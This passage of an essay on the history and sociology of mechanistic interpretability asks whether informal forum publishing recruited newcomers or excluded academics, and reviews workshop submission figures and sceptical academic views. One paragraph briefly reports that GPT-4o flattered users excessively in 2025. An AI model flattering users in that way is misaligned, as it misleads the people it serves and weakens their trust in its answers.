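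Saphra and Wiegreffe took part in the history they tell, although they thank Olah and Nanda for feedback. Their evidence for the complaints is mainly a handful of social media posts, which show that some prominent researchers were annoyed, but not how many didn't know about the forums or would have joined in if they had. Saphra and Wiegreffe also assign papers to a community based on how the lead authors entered the field and who they are connected to, so another historian might classify some papers differently.

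### How posts could bring newcomers in

Forum posts are free to publish and can draw comments the same day, so someone with a full-time job can try interpretability for a few weekends and find out whether they like it and whether anyone cares about the result.

Free teaching materials make it even easier to enter the field. Nanda published a list of 200 open problems around the start of 2023, and the ARENA course puts its exercises online. The community's first academic workshop, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) at ICML, kept some of these practices. It accepted teaching materials, giving ARENA's as an example, and clear explanations of ideas that earlier authors had explained poorly. The announcement on the Alignment Forum, *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), also invited software, datasets and negative results.

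Beginners can also see that people without the usual qualifications, such as Olah and Nanda, have succeeded. Their careers are weak evidence of an average beginner's chances, but they may still lead people to try.

All of this is plausible, and Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that the mechanistic community accounts for much of the field's growth. But people also had reasons to join besides the posts. AI companies offered high salaries, charities gave grants, and MATS provided mentors. Student societies at some elite universities discussed AI risk and interpretability over free meals. Language models also became famous after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which probably made many students curious about how they worked.

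The effect of informal publishing is just as hard to isolate in individual cases. Logan Smith might not have found the idea so early without the public post on sparse autoencoders, and might not have had time to pursue it without grants from the Long-Term Future Fund.

Concern about AI risk is an especially difficult rival explanation to separate out, because it may lead people both to post and to enter the field. People who worry about AI risk often read LessWrong already, so they would naturally publish there, and they also have a strong motive to do the research. Posting and entering the field would then be correlated even if no post had recruited anyone. The same concern could also put off academics who don't share it, which would make informal publishing look responsible for their absence.

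Informal posts probably matter most to people who haven't been selected for a programme. A student with a paid fellowship and a mentor would very likely have entered the field even if everyone had published only on arXiv, but a programmer in a city with no AI safety group might not have. This is hard to check because the best-documented newcomers are fellowship alumni, and MATS's surveys don't cover people who arrived without help or gave up before applying.

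### How informal publishing could keep academics out

Academics can't build on work they haven't seen, and they were least likely to see results that circulated in private Slack channels or at invitation-only workshops, since outsiders had no link to follow. Public forum posts were at least available to anyone who searched, though few academics had a reason to look there.

Articles on Anthropic's thread were much more likely to reach academics than forum posts by unknown authors. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that the discovery of induction heads excited NLP researchers. Researchers at Stanford also drew on it when designing new kinds of language model. Many academics therefore read some informal work, especially when it came from a famous laboratory.

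A second possible obstacle is credit. An academic who extends a forum post has little refereed work to cite when persuading referees that the question matters. Referees who know the forum may consider the extension obvious, and others may see no reason for it. A supervisor thinking about a student's job prospects could sensibly suggest a safer topic.

But an unrefereed idea can also be an opportunity, as it was for Nora Belrose and colleagues when they turned the logit lens into the tuned lens. For an academic willing to run the missing comparisons, the definitive paper may still be unwritten. There is no direct evidence on which effect is larger. The universities' tenure rules give academics a reason to publish papers, but they don't prevent anyone from starting with a post.

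Unfamiliar norms are harder to define. In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" and described its culture and research taste without giving a strict definition. The guide counted activation patching as mechanistic but excluded the paper it credited with the method. An NLP researcher reading this could reasonably conclude that acceptance in the field depended on personal connections.

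Shared tests can help with that, because researchers are likely to consider a method that does well on a public benchmark, whoever invented it. In 2025, BlackboxNLP ran a competition on locating circuits and causal variables in language models, which gave both communities the same problem to work on.

Academic rules kept some people out as well. ACL's former restriction on named preprints discouraged mechanistic researchers from submitting to its conferences. Belinkov publicly invited them to submit, and BlackboxNLP put some of them on a panel in 2023 to discuss the divide. On the panel, Nanda conceded that the mechanistic community's new interest in peer review had not extended to NLP venues. The old restriction is no longer a reason to stay away, since BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* (2026) accepts papers already on arXiv, regardless of when they were posted.

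### Doubts about interpretability itself

Some academics stay away because they don't think interpretability is worth doing. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) writes that everyone in the field is used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal. He wrote the essay for a meeting of academic and industry researchers that Goodfire and Anthropic organised in August 2025.

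Potts answers six objections, none of which concerns blogs, forums or peer review. Some critics think powerful networks are inherently impossible to explain. Others think AI is an engineering discipline and can progress without much theory, or that interpretability hasn't led to better models. Potts considers this last objection unfair, pointing out that a method for explaining image classifiers helped its inventors build a record-breaking one in 2013, and that induction heads led to improvements in state space models, an alternative to the usual design of language models.

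Potts finds the objection about safety the hardest to answer. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering users excessively. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's post-training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found a responsible circuit or used a mechanistic analysis to fix it. Potts still expects interpretability to help with safety in the long run, but he had no success story to offer.

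Potts thinks the field could recruit more of his colleagues with deeper theory, studies of phenomena that people care about, more practical improvements to models, and less dependence on AI safety as a motive. The last suggestion is the most relevant to the dispute about exclusion. If he is right, the safety motive that attracted many newcomers also helps keep some of his colleagues away, and putting every forum post on arXiv would do little to recruit a colleague who sees interpretability as a safety project that hasn't delivered.

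This is one professor's impression of his colleagues, and he didn't ask them systematically, but he has no obvious reason to defend the forums. Potts, a senior academic, also published the essay informally, as a draft on his university web page, because he wanted a wider discussion. He evidently saw no conflict between formal and informal publishing.

### Workshop submissions and attendance

The mechanistic interpretability workshop that began at ICML in 2024 has grown very quickly. *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026) reports submission counts for all three editions, and *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* (Lee and Arcuschin Moreno) gives an attendance figure for the second.

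The New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshop (NEMI) is a smaller, one-day regional meeting that moves between universities. Its third edition had nearly 300 attendees, significantly more than in earlier years, according to Boston University's *BU Hosts The 3rd New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026). BlackboxNLP (2025) received 99 submissions and accepted 28 full papers and 26 non-archival abstracts.

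| Workshop | Submissions | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| BlackboxNLP, 2018 | 75 | More than 600 sign-ups |
| Mechanistic interpretability, ICML, July 2024 | 143 | – |
| Mechanistic interpretability, NeurIPS, December 2025 | 320 | Over 600 |
| BlackboxNLP, November 2025 | 99 | – |
| Mechanistic interpretability, ICML, July 2026 | 801 | – |
| NEMI, August 2026 | Over 100 | Nearly 300 |

A dash marks a missing figure. BlackboxNLP met again in late October 2026, but its submission total is also missing.

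The BlackboxNLP workshop has stayed about the same size. The ACL Anthology's page for *BlackboxNLP* lists 29 papers in the 2019 proceedings, 44 in 2021, 30 in 2023 and 33 in 2025. ACL's main conferences have their own interpretability track, so an author with a strong paper may not need the workshop. The number of papers in a volume also depends on how many the organisers accept. These counts therefore don't show that academics lost interest.

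The two series' totals are hard to compare because their rules differ. The mechanistic interpretability workshop is entirely non-archival. For 2026, its organisers welcomed unpublished work, papers under review at NeurIPS and papers already accepted to ICML's main conference (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026). Authors could therefore submit a finished paper with almost no extra work, and the workshop's total includes papers that are also in other venues' totals.

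AI-written papers account for some of the recent growth. The share of submissions with a single author rose from about 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee found that these papers tended to contain more AI-generated text than average. They also rejected 59 submissions before review because the abstract made no sense or some references were blatantly invented. The rise in single-author papers may not mean that more independent newcomers are entering the field, because the trend isn't specific to interpretability. Single-author submissions to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* reportedly rose 13-fold in a year.

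Most of the increase came from papers with two or more authors, which rose from about 130 to about 610, while solo papers rose from about 13 to about 190. The multi-author papers also include AI-written ones, and Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee don't try to separate the effect of AI tools from the general growth of AI research.

Submissions rose more than fivefold between 2024 and 2026, after the community had turned to conferences, which makes it harder to credit informal publishing for the growth. Forum posts continued throughout and may have kept bringing people in, but the prospect of a recognised workshop may have attracted others who would never have written a post. The 2024 announcement called the workshop a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy, meaning that academics had started to accept mechanistic interpretability before the workshop existed.

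AI tools may also weaken the argument that posts are an easier way into the field. If an agent can run a simple experiment and write it up in a conference template, a paper takes little more work than a post. Readers' attention then becomes the main constraint. The 2026 workshop had room for only about 200 posters at the venue and accepted further papers as virtual posters.

### Where the communities overlap now

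Some of the people who once complained about the divide now help run joint events. Andreas, who joked about reinventing probing, was on the senior programme committee of NEMI (2025). Lee Sharkey of Goodfire, who co-wrote the original forum post on sparse autoencoders, was one of the keynote speakers. Saphra joined the committee for NEMI (2026), which was open to anyone regardless of experience but particularly encouraged submissions from graduate students at New England universities.

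Methods from informally published research now also appear in NLP's archival venues. The 2025 BlackboxNLP proceedings include a paper on circuit-finding software whose co-authors include Jack Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic. The workshop's organisers list mechanistic interpretability first among its topics.

Universities also treat the subject as ordinary academic work. Michael Hahn and three co-authors won second prize at the ICML workshop in 2024, and his university, Saarland, announced it in *Top Paper Prize at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2024). In a graduate course at Northeastern University (2026), doctoral students from other disciplines joined computer scientists and a mentor from David Bau's interpretability lab to study how language models represent concepts from their fields. The teams aimed to submit papers to NeurIPS, ICLR or ICML.

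The term "mechanistic interpretability" has spread along with the activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses it for any search for the causal mechanisms inside a network, and deliberately includes earlier research from NLP and computer vision. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, who are philosophers and computer scientists at the University of Copenhagen, want philosophers to help define terms such as "feature", which some researchers use for part of a network and others for a property of its input. The term "mechanistic interpretability" has also returned to computer vision, where Olah coined it, in *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, a workshop proposal on the philanthropic funding site Manifund.

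This makes growth harder to measure. If an NLP researcher who has studied attention heads since 2018 starts calling the work mechanistic, the number of papers with that label will rise even though nobody has entered the field. Some of the 801 submissions in 2026 probably came from such people. Counting authors and checking what each one worked on before would better show whether academics have moved into interpretability.

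### Data that would separate the explanations

The explanations predict different patterns, and researchers could check several of them with public records.

| Explanation | Pattern to expect if it is right | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Academics didn't see the work | More academics build on a result soon after it reaches arXiv | Affiliations of authors who cite or extend it, month by month |
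| They could get too little credit | The increase comes after a conference accepts the result | The same records, with the acceptance date |
| Unfamiliar norms put them off | People who read the work and tried to join in mention the culture when they leave | A survey of academics who considered the field |
| They doubted its value | Interest stays low even after refereed publication | The same survey, and the topics of their later papers |
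| Posts brought newcomers in | Many entrants were posting before they had a grant, fellowship or job | Dates of first posts, compared with grant lists and CVs |
| Money and mentors brought them in | Most entrants began posting only after they had support | The same dates |

A before-and-after comparison would need a control group, because interest in language models was rising everywhere. For example, academics might have written 20% of the follow-up work on a set of forum posts before the posts became preprints and 45% afterwards, while their share for similar posts that never became preprints rose from 20% to 30% over the same period. Subtracting the second group's 10-point gain from the first group's 25-point gain would leave at most about 15 percentage points due to the preprints. Even that could be too high, because authors tend to convert their best posts.

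A researcher could reduce this problem by matching posts by topic, author and early readership, or by looking at cases where chance delayed the preprint, as when arXiv rejected the grokking post. One case is very weak evidence, so the researcher would need to collect many.

A survey of academics who left would need even more care. Conference attendees are the easiest to reach, but they are mostly people who stayed. A better sample would include doctoral students and professors who cited one or two mechanistic papers between 2021 and 2023 and then published nothing on the subject. The survey should ask an open question about their reasons before offering a list, since many people will agree that a forum was off-putting if someone suggests it. It should also ask what they worked on instead, because someone who left for a better-funded topic was not kept out by informal publishing.

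At least one relevant study is under way. Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) describes a project, funded by the US National Science Foundation, that uses interviews or similar research to study how people use mechanistic interpretability, how they perceive it and what difficulties they encounter. If the researchers also speak to people who tried mechanistic interpretability and gave up, they could provide the first systematic evidence of why academics leave.
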